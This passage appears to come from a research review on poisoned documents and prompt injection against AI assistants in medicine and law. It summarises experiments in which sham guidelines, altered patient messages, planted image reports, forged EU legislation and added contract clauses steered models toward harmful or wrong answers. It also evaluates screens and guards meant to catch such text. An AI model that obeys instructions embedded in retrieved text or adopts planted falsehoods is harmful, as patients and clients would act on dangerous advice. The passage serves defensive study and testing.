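The user's expectations also affected how often models answered correctly when given ordinary misleading pages. On general health questions, GPT-5 was right 47.4% of the time when the user leaned toward the correct answer and 36.5% when the user leaned toward the wrong one. For a smaller DeepSeek model, the figures were 53.1% and 22.9%. A patient who believes a false claim is therefore more likely to get an answer that supports it.

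Amirshahi and colleagues also report that models can remain accurate when the retrieved documents include helpful ones. This seems to conflict with the sham-guideline results, in which models often chose the wrong text even when the right one was beside it. One likely reason is that a page recommending a treatment openly contradicts a page rejecting it, whereas two guidelines that differ by one deleted sentence appear to agree. A second source probably helps most when its disagreement with the first is easy to detect.

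### Documents and messages with embedded instructions

The false pages in that experiment contained only claims. Lee, Jang and Choi (2026), in *MPIB*, tested medical documents, such as a compromised guideline update, that also contained embedded instructions. They gave these documents to 13 openly available models, seven general and six trained for medicine. Another model graded the harm in each answer from 0 to 4.

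Depending on the model, 53.1% to 92.2% of the answers were at least moderately harmful (grade 2 or higher), and 1.6% to 64.1% were severely harmful (grade 3 or 4). The poisoned document was always in the context, so these rates apply to cases where it has already been retrieved.

The two thresholds can give different impressions of the same model. Qwen 2.5 32B had a moderate-or-worse rate of 59.4% but a severe rate of 1.6%. Lee, Jang and Choi explain that many of the moderate failures involved framing, citations or formatting, not treatment advice that could seriously injure someone. A buyer who saw only the first rate might reject a model that was among the safest in the test.

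The severe rates are uncertain for two reasons.

- *Few cases:* the published percentages correspond to 64 test cases per model. Qwen's 1.6% is therefore a single case, and its 95% interval runs from about 0.3% to 8.3%.
- *Unreadable grades:* the judge returned a valid grade only 72.8% of the time across all the attack tests, and the researchers counted every invalid grade as unsafe. Qwen's rate leaves room for at most one such case, but the highest rates may include many.

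Two clinicians rated 300 answers and agreed on whether the harm was severe in 97.3% of them. This shows that people can apply the scale consistently, but it doesn't measure whether the judge was right. A second judge agreed with the first on severe harm in 75% to 78.5% of the poisoned-document cases.

*Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (Lee, Jun and colleagues, *JAMA Network Open*, 2025) tested a different route, in which the patient's message is altered before it reaches the model, as malicious software in a browser might do. The study used 12 scenarios and three small commercial models: GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku. The researchers ran each scenario on each model three times with the altered message and three times without.

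The models gave the unsafe recommendation in 102 of 108 altered dialogues (94.4%) and in 4 of 108 controls (3.7%). GPT-4o mini and Gemini gave it every time in the altered dialogues, and Claude gave it in 30 of 36. Two turns later, after the simulated patient had asked about safety, 75 of the 108 altered dialogues still contained the unsafe recommendation. The attack doesn't explain all of those, because 10 of the 36 control dialogues about opioids also ended with mildly inappropriate advice.

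The paper's table lists four high-harm and five extremely high-harm scenarios, but its results imply five and four. Using the table's labels, the attack succeeded in 33 of 36 high-harm dialogues (91.7%) and 42 of 45 extremely high-harm ones (93.3%). The paper reports these two percentages the other way round, which hardly affects the conclusion. All six of the attack's failures involved Claude, three on thalidomide in pregnancy and three on opioids for coughs.

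These results bear only indirectly on poisoned documents. The altered message appeared to come from the user, whose instructions models are supposed to follow. The same words in a retrieved document would have no such authority under OpenAI's rules. Screening documents would also miss this attack, because it didn't change any. The experiment comes closest to document poisoning where the added text imitated published research or guidelines, and the models went along with it. But the text also contained instructions, so the experiment can't show how well the false evidence would have worked alone.

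### Getting false text and images retrieved

Both the guideline tests and the health-page tests put the false document directly into the context. In *On the Vulnerability of Applying Retrieval-Augmented Generation within Knowledge-Intensive Application Domains*, Xian, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied the earlier step, in which a search system retrieves the document. They tried 225 combinations of document collection, search model, question and planted information in medical question answering. They found that a search system would accurately retrieve the planted document for anyone who asked a question the attacker had chosen.

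They call the attack universal because the planted document can carry many kinds of information. Adding the unrelated content shifted the document's vector, but the document stayed similar enough to the question to rank highly. The experiment measured retrieval, and some of the planted information was personal data instead of medical advice. The finding therefore supports a high value for the chance of retrieval, the second factor in the risk calculation, when an attacker can predict the question, but it provides no adoption rate.

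Medical systems can also search by image. A radiology assistant might search a collection of earlier X-rays for those that resemble the new one, then give the model the closest match and its written report. In *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) planted altered image-and-report pairs in such collections. The planted pairs made up less than 1% of each collection, and the attacker didn't know which images users would submit. Across five models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5, average performance fell by 8.78% compared with a clean collection.

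The average is low partly because most searches returned a genuine pair. On one set of multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays, GPT-5 scored 81.2% with a clean collection, on a scale where guessing scores 0. It scored 70.3% or 72.3% with the poisoned collection, depending on the search model. It scored 44.4% on the questions for which the system had retrieved a planted pair. Those questions may have been harder, so the planted pairs may not explain the whole drop.

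Yang and colleagues argue that a model will often correct an obvious medical error but accept a change to something doctors might reasonably disagree about, such as how urgent a finding is. Their subtle changes usually did more damage than an older method that used openly false text, though the difference was sometimes small. GPT-5, for example, scored 47.0% with the older method and 44.4% with the new one on the same questions, counting only those with a planted pair. The result is still consistent with the guideline test, since in both cases the model has little visible evidence that anything is wrong.

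### Larger, newer and medically trained models

In the Mount Sinai discharge-note study, larger models generally accepted fewer falsehoods. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters accepted more than 45% on average, while those above 30 billion usually accepted less than 25%. Gemma 3 4B was among the worst, at 63.6%, and GPT-4o accepted 10.6%. However, the mid-sized gpt-oss-20B did better than many larger models.

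Medical training did not reliably protect models. The Lancet reports that the medically trained models in that study consistently did worse than the general ones. In the test by Lee, Jang and Choi, the severe-harm rate ranged from 21.9% to 64.1% for the six medical models and from 1.6% to 37.5% for the seven general ones. Several of the medical models were small or built on old general models, so medical training may not be the cause. But a hospital shouldn't assume that a product with a medical label will resist false documents better than a general one.

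Models that reason step by step before answering may do better. The three such models in the sham-guideline experiment averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 57.4% for the other 18. Three models are too few to settle the question, and the paper gives conflicting p-values for the comparison, 0.054 and below 0.001.

The newest commercial models in these experiments date from 2025, and they did not do clearly better than earlier models. When given a misleading page written by people, GPT-5 answered 43.4% of general health questions correctly and GPT-4.1 answered 37.7%, a difference that chance could explain. In a small follow-up to the altered-message study, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each recommended thalidomide to a pregnant patient in all five attack attempts, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in four of five.

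Later models probably catch more falsehoods that contradict textbooks. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 already relied mostly on their training in the test with noisy scientific search results. There is less reason to expect progress in detecting a deleted allergy or a plausible but wrong potassium level, which a model can't recognize from medical knowledge. A hospital that buys a 2026 model should test these two kinds of falsehood separately.

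### Choosing a rate for a local estimate

The earlier risk calculation, in which 30 of every 10,000 questions bring in a false document, used an adoption rate of 46%. The rate in the medical tests differs, depending on what else the model is given to read.

| What the model receives | Rate used | Bad answers that readers miss, per 10,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine guideline first, sham second | 17.7% | 2.7 |
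| One misleading page by people | 38.2% | 5.7 |
| Sham guideline first, genuine second | 63.3% | 9.5 |
| One page written from scratch to mislead | 79.0% | 11.9 |

The rates for single pages are the drops in GPT-5's accuracy on general health questions compared with no document. The guideline rates are averages for 21 models, and choosing a sham isn't the same as giving dangerous advice. The table is therefore only a rough guide, but it shows how much the surrounding documents matter. Changing only the order of the same two guidelines more than triples the estimate.

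All four rows keep the invented assumption that readers miss half of the errors. The Mount Sinai study doesn't provide a better estimate because the researchers did not examine health outcomes or users' trust, as The Lancet points out. That estimate has to come from experiments in which physicians receive wrong advice from an AI model and decide whether to follow it.

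## Tests in law

A genuine legal document can mislead when it doesn't apply to the client's situation. Its rule may be out of date, or may apply only in another state or to another kind of party. Forged legal documents also exist, but a law firm is less likely to encounter them.

### When a genuine document is wrong for the question

*Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (Taranukhin and Shwartz, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of someone who has lost a federal civil case against the US Department of Veterans Affairs and asks whether they have 30 days to appeal. One appellate rule sets a 30-day limit for ordinary civil cases, but a neighboring rule gives 60 days when a federal agency is a party. A model that retrieved only the ordinary rule would cite real, relevant law but give the wrong deadline. A client who asked on day 40 might then give up, even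 though there was still time to appeal.

Legal documents can be false for a question in several ways.

| Fault | Example |
|---|---|
| Wrong jurisdiction | One state's notice period, applied to a lease in another state |
| Repealed or amended text | A German rule that tenants must object to a termination notice by signed letter, although an email has been enough since January 2025 |
| Overruled case | A judgment whose rule a later court has rejected |
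| Unsupported claim | A real case cited for something the court did not decide |
| Wrong authority | A dissenting judge's opinion presented as the court's ruling |
| Wrong facts | The 30-day appeal limit, applied to a case against a federal agency |

The text of an overruled judgment does not show that a later court rejected it. As *LegalBench* (2023) notes, lawyers must check that each case they cite is still good law, usually by reading what later courts wrote about it. Models can help with this but make many mistakes. In *Validate Your Authority* (2026), the highest accuracy in classifying how a later court treated a case was 79.1% with broad categories and 67.7% with finer ones. *Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) reports that in *Do LLMs Truly Understand When a Precedent Is Overruled?* (2025), models were less accurate on nineteenth-century cases than on modern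 ones.

### From invented cases to misused ones

The best-known test of legal research tools, run by Stanford researchers in 2024, covered products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters that searched real legal databases. Depending on the product, between 17% and 33% of the answers were wrong or cited a source that didn't support them. These results are now mostly out of date because the products and the models behind them have changed.

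Retrieval seems to have changed the kind of error as well as the number. *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (2026) observes that earlier systems invented citations, while those with retrieval tend to cite real documents that are out of date or incomplete. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a model judge checked 5,140 numbered citations from 15 models and found that 45.2% pointed to a real provision that didn't support the claim, while only 1.6% pointed to a provision that didn't exist. Checking only whether each provision exists would therefore have caught about 3% of the bad citations.

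GPT-5.4 cited the correct provision 90.3% of the time, and Nemotron 49B only 23.1%. The wrong citations were in the models' answers, not in source documents, but a memo that contains one becomes a poisoned context document once a lawyer saves it to the firm's drive.

Supplying good documents doesn't prevent such errors. In *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026), experienced defenders asked Google's NotebookLM 100 questions, with a small set of relevant briefs available to it. They found problems in 66% of the answers. That figure includes answers that were merely incomplete or too long, so it isn't comparable with the Stanford range.

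### Altered EU legislation

The fullest test of deliberately altered legal text is *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues, 2026). It uses 1,127 four-option multiple-choice questions based on EUR-Lex, the official collection of EU law. Each question concerns two linked acts, such as a regulation and a later one that repeals, corrects or extends it. The questions cover seven such relationships, with 161 on each. Gemini 3 Flash wrote them, and three other models, rather than lawyers, audited a sample of 100.

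Seven models answered the legal questions with no document, with the authentic texts and with altered versions. Gemini 3 Flash altered the texts after seeing the question and the correct answer. It was given four main strategies and told not to state a wrong answer outright. For comparison, the seven models also answered medical exam questions with no document, with helpful passages written by a model, and with altered passages.

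- *Temporal:* change when a rule takes effect or expires.
- *Scope:* change which people, places or activities a rule covers.
- *Relational:* change which act prevails over another or depends on it.
- *Contextual:* add side material that suggests a wrong reading.

One text could combine several strategies, so the results don't show which works best.

One question was which rules governed catches of saithe and herring on December 30, 1983. A new regulation had replaced the saithe quotas, while herring remained under an older regulation. The altered version added a clause applying the new regulation to all fishing voyages and moved the herring provisions to a less obvious place. These changes made the option that put both fish under the new regulation look correct.

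The prompt told models to use the texts when relevant and reliable, but to watch for incomplete or misleading details. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | EU law, no document | EU law, authentic | EU law, altered | Medicine, no document | Medicine, helpful | Medicine, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 4B | 43.7 | 79.8 | 17.7 | 64.1 | 67.1 | 11.0 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 50.1 | 86.1 | 20.3 | 67.3 | 68.1 | 18.9 |
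| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.7 | 68.0 | 31.8 | 62.6 | 63.7 | 11.9 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 53.4 | 87.3 | 19.5 | 67.6 | 68.8 | 13.0 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 53.9 | 88.4 | 13.7 | 80.7 | 82.9 | 51.5 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 62.6 | 92.5 | 13.4 | 84.1 | 86.4 | 54.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.5 | 97.5 | 14.0 | 86.9 | 89.7 | 18.8 |

Six of the seven models scored below 25%, the score expected from random guessing, on altered EU law, so the changes led them to particular wrong answers rather than just making their answers random.

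Altering a small share of the legal text caused most of the drop in accuracy. When the researchers altered a fifth of the text, GPT-OSS 20B answered 35.7% of the questions correctly, compared with 88.4% with authentic texts and 53.9% with no document.

It's less clear that the models were wrong to trust the text. The altered regulation read like a real one, the models had no second copy to check it against, and a lawyer in the same position might have chosen the same answer. The models' scores without the documents also probably overstate what they knew. Molfetta and colleagues designed the questions to be unanswerable without the source texts, yet the models got 44% to 71% of them right. Clues in the answer options may explain some of that. On three other sets of legal questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 65.4% when it saw only the options.

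Molfetta and colleagues conclude that models are more easily misled in law than in medicine, but their results only partly support this. The four smallest models scored lower on altered medical passages than on altered legal ones, and most of the contrast between the fields comes from the two GPT-OSS models. Altered text reduced accuracy more in law than in medicine for six of the seven models when the baseline was authentic or helpful text, but more in medicine for five of the seven when the baseline was no document. The baseline matters because authentic text improved accuracy much more in law than in medicine.

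### Whether larger models defer more

The study also reports that larger models are more deferential. Its main example is that GPT-OSS 120B scored 13.4% on altered EU law, while the much smaller Qwen 3 8B scored 20.3%. But these models come from different companies and differ in training as well as size. Comparing models within a family is fairer, and it shows that size has almost no effect. Qwen's score on altered law rose from 17.7% at 4 billion parameters to 20.3% at 8 billion, and GPT-OSS's went from 13.7% at 20 billion to 13.4% at 120 billion.

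Molfetta and colleagues also rely on an index in which a lower value means more deference. If A is a model's accuracy with authentic text and F is its accuracy with altered text, the index is

1 − (A − F) / (1 − F) = (1 − A) / (1 − F)

The index is flawed because, as the simplified form on the right shows, it falls whenever a model gets better at using authentic text, even if its resistance to altered text stays the same. The index is 0.202 / 0.823, or about 0.25, for Qwen 3 4B and 0.139 / 0.797, or about 0.17, for Qwen 3 8B. The larger model therefore scores as more deferential, although it answered more questions correctly from the altered text.

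With no document, GPT-OSS 120B scored about nine points higher than the 20B version, but it lost this advantage when it read a forged regulation. The larger model in each family did better on altered medical passages, though, and larger models generally accepted fewer falsehoods in the Mount Sinai discharge-note study. Molfetta and colleagues suggest that models trained to reason at length may be better at rationalizing a false text, but they didn't isolate that effect, and they ran the GPT-OSS models at low reasoning effort.

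### Past decisions with the wrong outcome

Experiments with planted precedents are scarce, and the closest one used company policies instead of court decisions. Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions*, wrote 65 borderline requests under nine policies, including Airbnb refunds, Apple warranties and US tax-penalty relief. A model received the written policy, a request and three similar past cases. The researchers then changed only the recorded outcome of those cases, from denied to approved.

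The change raised the approval rate of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash by 39.1 percentage points. The effect on six Claude and GPT models depended on their size.

| Family | Small model | Middle model | Large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | Haiku 5.5: +28.2 points | Sonnet 5.5: +11.0 | Opus 5.5: −4.4 |
| GPT | GPT-6 Luna: +23.3 | GPT-6.1 Terra: +3.8 | GPT-6.1 Sol: −3.1 |

Chance could explain the results for Terra, Opus and Sol. These models are much newer than those in the EU test, and within each family the larger ones followed the false outcomes less. The difference in task probably matters too. In the refund test, the genuine policy was beside the false outcomes, so a capable model could apply the policy and ignore them. In the EU test, the forged text was the only copy of the rule, so even a more capable model would have had no correct version in its context to apply.

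Past outcomes may have influenced a model even when their average effect was near zero. With a second set of past cases, approved outcomes raised Opus's approval rate for 11 requests and lowered it for 20.

Removing the outcomes didn't make the past cases neutral either. All six Claude and GPT models approved fewer requests, by 13 to 41 points, when the past cases had stronger grounds for approval. DeepSeek's response to one Airbnb request suggests why. A guest wanted a refund because the hot water ran out after ten minutes. DeepSeek called this a minor inconvenience when the past cases involved guests who had no hot water or no water at all. An unbalanced selection of genuine, accurately described cases could therefore change a model's advice.

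Yao and colleagues also used a keyword search to select past cases from a larger store. Reversing the stored outcomes shifted DeepSeek's decisions by 24.9 points, or by 15.6 when the store held no near-copies of the request. These figures apply only to borderline requests. Courts also differ from refund desks because a precedent can bind a later court, and following it is often correct. A direct legal test would be to add an altered judgment to a case-law collection and check whether the assistant repeats the judgment's false rule.

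### When the search misses part of the law

A search can also mislead by returning a statute without the judgment that limits it. In *Judgement Day*, Murugapandian (2026) calls the result statutory myopia, meaning that a model follows the retrieved text and disregards a controlling case it learned in training. Murugapandian tested GPT-5, DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 239 LegalBench questions, first with no documents and then with search results that left out the main precedent. Accuracy fell from 87% to 78%, according to *Reasoning Over Recall*, Murugapandian's summary of the work.

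Most of the drop came from questions about hearsay, which is roughly a statement made outside court and offered to prove what it asserts. Accuracy on these questions fell by 21 points. *Technical Setup of "Reasoning Over Recall"* lists 94 of them among the 239 questions. If every question counted equally, they account for about 8 of the 9 points lost overall (94/239 × 21). Accuracy on the other questions, about trademarks and courts' authority over defendants, hardly changed.

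Murugapandian attributes the harm to models applying a federal rule that admits some hearsay and failing to apply *Crawford v. Washington*, a Supreme Court case that can bar such evidence in criminal trials. This may be right, but in LegalBench's published hearsay task, models decide whether evidence is hearsay, not whether a court must exclude it, and *Crawford* doesn't affect that classification. The design also lacked a condition with both the rule and the case, so the harm of omitting the case can't be separated from the harm of adding any legal text at all.

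The developer's prompt affected the size of the drop. It was as high as 12.1% for models told to reason like judges who follow the strict wording of a law, and as low as 3.8% for some told to take a broader approach. Telling a legal assistant to keep strictly to the supplied text might therefore increase the risk.

Chae, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Case Law*, tested missing provisions more directly. They had GPT-4o write multiple-choice questions about South Korean fire-safety law and kept 3,395 that each require two linked provisions. Under one fire rule, for example, whether a floor counts as windowless depends on floor area, which a different decree defines. When the researchers withheld the second provision, the correct choice was that the supplied information wasn't enough to answer the question.

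GPT-4o made that choice 72.1% of the time, though it may have had an advantage on questions it had written itself. Four open models did so 43.0% to 54.4% of the time. When given both provisions, all five models answered 79% to 86% of the questions correctly. A buyer who tested only with complete law would have rated Qwen 3 32B slightly above GPT-4o and missed that it was much more likely to answer without the necessary provision. Further training on legal text made both Qwen models tested more likely to answer without that provision, even though it improved their answers when the law was complete. The scoring is strict because it counts a specific answer as a failure even if the model remembered the missing definition correctly.

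### Choosing the version in force

Sometimes the search finds the right statute but the wrong version. Prior and colleagues tested this with 312 questions on German law whose answers differ between the old and new texts. One concerns an auditor whose negligent report in March 2020 cost a company €1.2 million. At the time, the law capped damages at €1 million, so if a model applies today's €1.5 million cap, its answer will wrongly give the company full compensation.

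The researchers compared answers based on training alone, on ordinary web search, and on a retrieval system that identifies the date of the events and searches only the versions of the law in force at that time. The table gives the percentage of fully correct conclusions on questions that need one provision.

| Law the question needs | Model | No documents | Web search | Retrieval by date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
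| Changed after training | GPT-5.1 | 40.0 | 47.0 | 83.5 |
| Changed after training | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 24.3 | 63.5 | 87.0 |
| An older version | GPT-5.2 | 49.6 | 46.9 | 72.6 |
| An older version | Claude Opus 4.5 | 35.4 | 63.7 | 78.8 |
| An older version | DeepSeek V3.2 | 37.2 | 39.8 | 50.4 |

Web search did worse on events before late 2014 than on later ones, probably because search engines favor current text. The figures with no documents are somewhat too low because the prompt in that condition told models to rely on supplied legal texts when there were none, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 declined to answer 22 of its 115 questions.

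A model can also reach the right conclusion through bad reasoning. With no documents, GPT-5.1 reached the right conclusion on 40% of the questions about recent changes, but its reasoning was fully correct on none of them. Many of the questions have only two possible answers, so a model can be right by luck. A legal test should therefore score the conclusion separately from the version of the law the model relied on.

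### Documents that contradict each other

Retrieving both versions of a statute helps only if the model detects that they differ. *LegalWiz* provides a way to test this by generating artificial legal documents with six types of planted contradiction, some within one document and some between two. It combines automatic detection with human checks to keep the contradictions plausible. These documents can show whether an assistant reports a conflict, but real conflicts are often less obvious. Two judgments may use different words for the same rule, or appear to disagree because their facts differ.

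A law firm can build a smaller test from its own work. The tester asks the assistant each question with no document, with the statute alone, and with the statute and its controlling case. A fourth version adds an outdated copy of the statute, and the assistant should say which copy applies and why. Suppose the assistant answers 85 of 100 questions correctly with no document, 70 with the statute alone, and 92 with the statute and the case. The firm should then fix its search so that it also retrieves the case, because that would raise the score from 70 to 92, while removing the statute would raise it only to 85.

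## Screening documents before the model reads them

A screen scores each piece of text and acts on any that scores above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more bad documents but also flags more good ones. If the screen removes the controlling case from a set of legal documents, it can mislead the model just as a search that missed the case would.

A screen can run when a document enters the corpus, after a search retrieves a passage, or when a tool returns its output. Screening on entry happens once per document, so it can be slow and thorough, but it doesn't cover text from a live web search. Screening after retrieval covers everything the model is about to read, but the user has to wait for it on every question.

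*Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) describes a gate that can block a tool's output, pass it on with a warning, or put it in quotation marks to show that it is data. False alarms are especially harmful here because they make the assistant less useful, and operators are less likely to notice this than a missed attack.

### What each kind of screen can detect

| Signal | What the screen does | Fluent false assertion | Embedded instruction |
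|---|---|---|---|
| Word patterns | Looks for phrases common in known attacks | No | Only in familiar wording |
| Text statistics | Flags improbable wording or unusual vectors | Rarely | Only if oddly written |
| Similarity to a question | Flags passages built around a likely question | Only if someone wrote it to rank highly | Only if someone wrote it to rank highly |
| Similarity to other passages | Removes groups of near-identical passages | Only if there are several copies | Only if there are several copies |
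| Signals inside the model | Measures how a passage affects the model's internal activity | Sometimes | Sometimes |
| Trained classifier | Scores resemblance to labeled attacks | Not if the labels cover only instructions | If it resembles the training examples |
| Language model as judge | Applies a written test to the text | If it contradicts the model's training or another document | Usually |

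The most common text statistic is *perplexity*, which measures how improbable a language model rates a piece of text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ ln pᵢ)

Here n is the number of tokens, and pᵢ is the probability the model gives to token i after reading the earlier ones. If every token had a probability of 1/20, the perplexity would be 20. Garbled text scores much higher, but changing a dose from 5 mg to 50 mg hardly affects the score.

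Munir, Ononto and colleagues (2026) point out in *TRIS* that poisoned text written by a model is often more fluent than genuine web pages. In *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions*, Heimann, Taylor and Jacob (2026) sampled genuine contracts from two collections and found words broken by stray spaces in 90% of one sample and all of the other. A perplexity screen might therefore flag a badly scanned contract but miss a well-written poisoned document.

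Screens based on similarity look for signs that someone wrote a passage to be retrieved. Xian and colleagues noticed that genuine passages are often not very close to the question that retrieves them. With one search model, the angle between the two vectors was about 70°, a cosine of only 0.34. Their screen measures how far a document's vector x lies from a reference set of clean documents:

d(x) = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

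Here μ is the average of the clean vectors, and Σ describes how they normally vary. The same difference therefore counts for more in a direction where clean documents vary little than in one where they vary a lot. The screen caught nearly all of the researchers' own poisoned documents and more than 95% of PoisonedRAG's.

The defender must first collect clean documents for the questions that need protection. Xian and colleagues set the threshold for flagging a document so that 5% of the clean reference documents scored above it. At that rate, a library of 100,000 good documents would produce about 5,000 false alarms. The screen would probably miss an honest mistake in a guideline, because nobody wrote the guideline to target one question.

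Other screens use signals inside the model, such as its activations (the numbers it computes while reading) or how unevenly its attention is spread across passages. Customers of commercial models usually lack the access these screens require. Because the screens measure a passage's influence rather than its style, they can flag a fluent falsehood. But they may also flag a genuine passage that has a strong influence because it is the only one that answers the question.

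Xu and colleagues conclude that many defenses look for anomalies, while recent attacks use text that fits the corpus. Of the 64 attack studies they surveyed, 42 started by poisoning the stored documents, but only 4 of the 56 defense studies focused mainly on protecting those documents or tracing bad ones. One method in their survey, RAGShield, compares numbers across sources and over time. It might catch an altered potassium value if there is a second record to compare it with.

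### Thirteen attacks against seven defenses

*Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) compares 13 attacks and seven defenses under the same conditions. Seven of the attacks are designed to produce a particular false answer, and the other six to make the system refuse to answer. The table covers the seven false-answer attacks on 100 questions from Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches. GPT-4o mini answered from five retrieved passages and was right 82% of the time without an attack.

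| Defense | What it does | Attack success | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 51% to 97% | 1% to 33% |
| Perplexity | Removes improbable text | 50% to 98% | 0% to 34% |
| Vector length | Removes passages with unusually long vectors | 50% to 97% | 0% to 34% |
| Paraphrasing | Rewords the question before the search | 60% to 96% | 0% to 27% |
| InstructRAG | Asks the model to judge whether the passages help | 36% to 62% | 37% to 57% |
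| AstuteRAG | Merges the passages with the model's own knowledge | 33% to 69% | 23% to 48% |
| RobustRAG | Combines answers from separate passages | 23% to 31% | 39% to 46% |
| TrustRAG | Removes suspicious groups, then uses the model's own knowledge too | 3% to 6% | 68% to 72% |

The perplexity and vector-length screens made almost no difference to attack success rates. Those rates are a safer guide than the benchmark's figures for how many texts each screen classified correctly, some of which can't be right. For three attacks, the benchmark reports no false positives or false negatives for the perplexity screen, but an overall accuracy of only 14% to 46%.

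TrustRAG looks far better, but part of its success probably comes from its second stage. If TrustRAG removes every passage, the model can still answer a general-knowledge question from its training. The model couldn't do that for a question about a patient's potassium level or a company's refund limit.

The benchmark's larger corpora show another problem with TrustRAG. Zhang and colleagues added five correct passages per test question to one corpus and 30 to another, which made the attacks less successful even without a screen. On Natural Questions, PoisonedRAG's success rate fell from 62% to 11% with five added passages and to 3% with 30. The success rate of CorruptRAG's model-written version fell from 88% to 50% and then to 20%.

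In the researchers' tests on the Natural Questions corpus with five added passages, TrustRAG wrongly flagged 78% to 98% of the good passages, depending on the attack. The loss of accuracy was clearest on another question set, SQuAD, with 30 added passages, where the system under attack answered 60% to 97% of the questions correctly without TrustRAG and 48% to 56% with it. TrustRAG cut the success rate of one attack from 33% to 5%, but the other six succeeded at most 4% of the time even without it.

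The likely reason is that the added passages resembled one another, as planted passages do, because a model had written them all and each began with the test question. A company's genuine list of frequently asked questions has the same features, so a filter like this could remove the best source in the corpus. A hospital could still write and add several accurate passages for each of its most dangerous questions, but it should check that its screen doesn't delete them.

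### A layered filter and its costs

TRIS, the filter built by Munir and colleagues, combines several signals in three steps.

- *Grouping:* a second embedding model turns the retrieved passages into new vectors, and the filter sorts them into three groups and keeps the largest.
- *Overlap:* the filter removes passages whose opening closely matches the question.
- *Model check:* a language model answers the question without documents, then judges each passage separately. The filter drops a passage only if it strongly contradicts that answer and shows no evidence of a genuine update.

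The table shows the results of the PoisonedRAG attack on 100 questions from each of three sets, with 50 retrieved passages per question. The recommended setup uses grouping and overlap, and runs the model check only when the two disagree.

| | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success without TRIS | 67% | 87% | 64% |
| Attack success with TRIS | 3% | 14% | 4% |
| Correct answers without TRIS | 33% | 13% | 32% |
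| Correct answers with TRIS | 74% | 58% | 76% |
| Correct answers with no attack | 76% | 74% | 82% |

Nearly all of the benefit on Natural Questions came from the overlap step, which by itself lowered attack success from 67% to 4%. Grouping alone lowered it to 33%, and the model check alone left it nearly unchanged at 68%. The overlap step works so well because PoisonedRAG's passages repeat the question.

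Attackers who know how a screen works can adapt to it. When Munir and colleagues simulated such attacks, 32% got past the grouping and overlap checks. Running the model check on every question cut that to 15% and raised the share of correct answers from 43% to 61%, but it added 16 to 19 seconds per question. The grouping and overlap checks together take about 12 milliseconds.

More screening didn't always help. Against the original attack, running all three steps on every question let 9% through, compared with 3% for grouping and overlap alone. Munir and colleagues attribute this to the model check, which sometimes removed genuine passages that were worded differently from the model's own answer.

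The filter also failed when the system retrieved only five passages. Attacks then succeeded 85% to 93% of the time, compared with 3% to 4% when it retrieved ten or more. The researchers say this is because grouping is unreliable with so few passages. Another likely cause is that TRIS returns the original passages if it has removed all of them, which could easily happen when all five are planted.

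The model check depends on what the model learned in training. When Munir and colleagues asked about ten events that happened after training, the check made no judgment on any of them and removed none of the 50 good passages. That is sensible, but the check would probably miss a wrong potassium value for the same reason. Grouping and overlap would probably miss it too if it appeared in only one ordinary laboratory report.

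### Guards on tool outputs

Companies also use small classifiers, often called *guards*, that are trained on examples of attacks and harmless text to find embedded instructions. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) tested 15 guards on text that software tools return to agents, such as calendar entries and payment records. Liu ran the correct tool calls for two sets of agent tasks without any attack, so every flagged output was a false alarm.

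On one of these sets, called AgentDojo, the guards flagged between 0% and 78.5% of the harmless outputs. On the other, the highest rate was 93.1%. A guard called PIGuard gave its maximum score to a message confirming a password change. It flagged 29.5% of the AgentDojo outputs, which would have stopped 59.8% of the tasks because each task produces several outputs.

Published detection scores were a poor guide to performance on these outputs. With the threshold set to allow 1% false alarms, PIGuard caught 95.1% of the attacks in a benchmark called BIPIA but only 2.1% of those in AgentDojo. Its developers had trained it on 1,116 complete examples from BIPIA. A guard from Horizon Labs, trained on text resembling agents' inputs, did best on both agent sets, catching 82.2% of the attacks in one and 100% in the other, but it caught only 37.7% of those in BIPIA.

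False-alarm rates were more consistent than detection rates between the two agent sets. They are easier for a buyer to measure, since the test needs only a few hundred harmless documents of the kind the system normally reads. A buyer can run this test before testing any attacks and reject guards whose false alarms would make the assistant unusable.

### Eleven guards on legal contracts

In 2026, Heimann, Taylor and Jacob tested 11 guards on 683 private commercial contracts and 510 public ones from a collection called CUAD. They work for Ivo AI, a contract-review company, so they have a commercial interest in how well such screening works. Other researchers can repeat the test on the public contracts, but the private ones are confidential.

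Heimann and colleagues assumed that the other party to a contract had added text to mislead an AI reviewer. The reviewer had to decide whether the contract promised measurable service levels, such as a minimum uptime. The researchers divided the added texts into three types.

- *Unauthorized review directions* tell the reviewer what to conclude, leave out or cite. The study used nine, some resembling familiar attacks on chatbots and others resembling contract clauses.
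- *Unauthorized scope claims* give no command. They assert that lawyers have already settled the question, or that the relevant terms are elsewhere and outside the review. The study used three.
- *Harmless controls* show whether a guard reacts to any added text. One was an ordinary clause about sending notices, and the other asked AI reviewers to include the contract's date.

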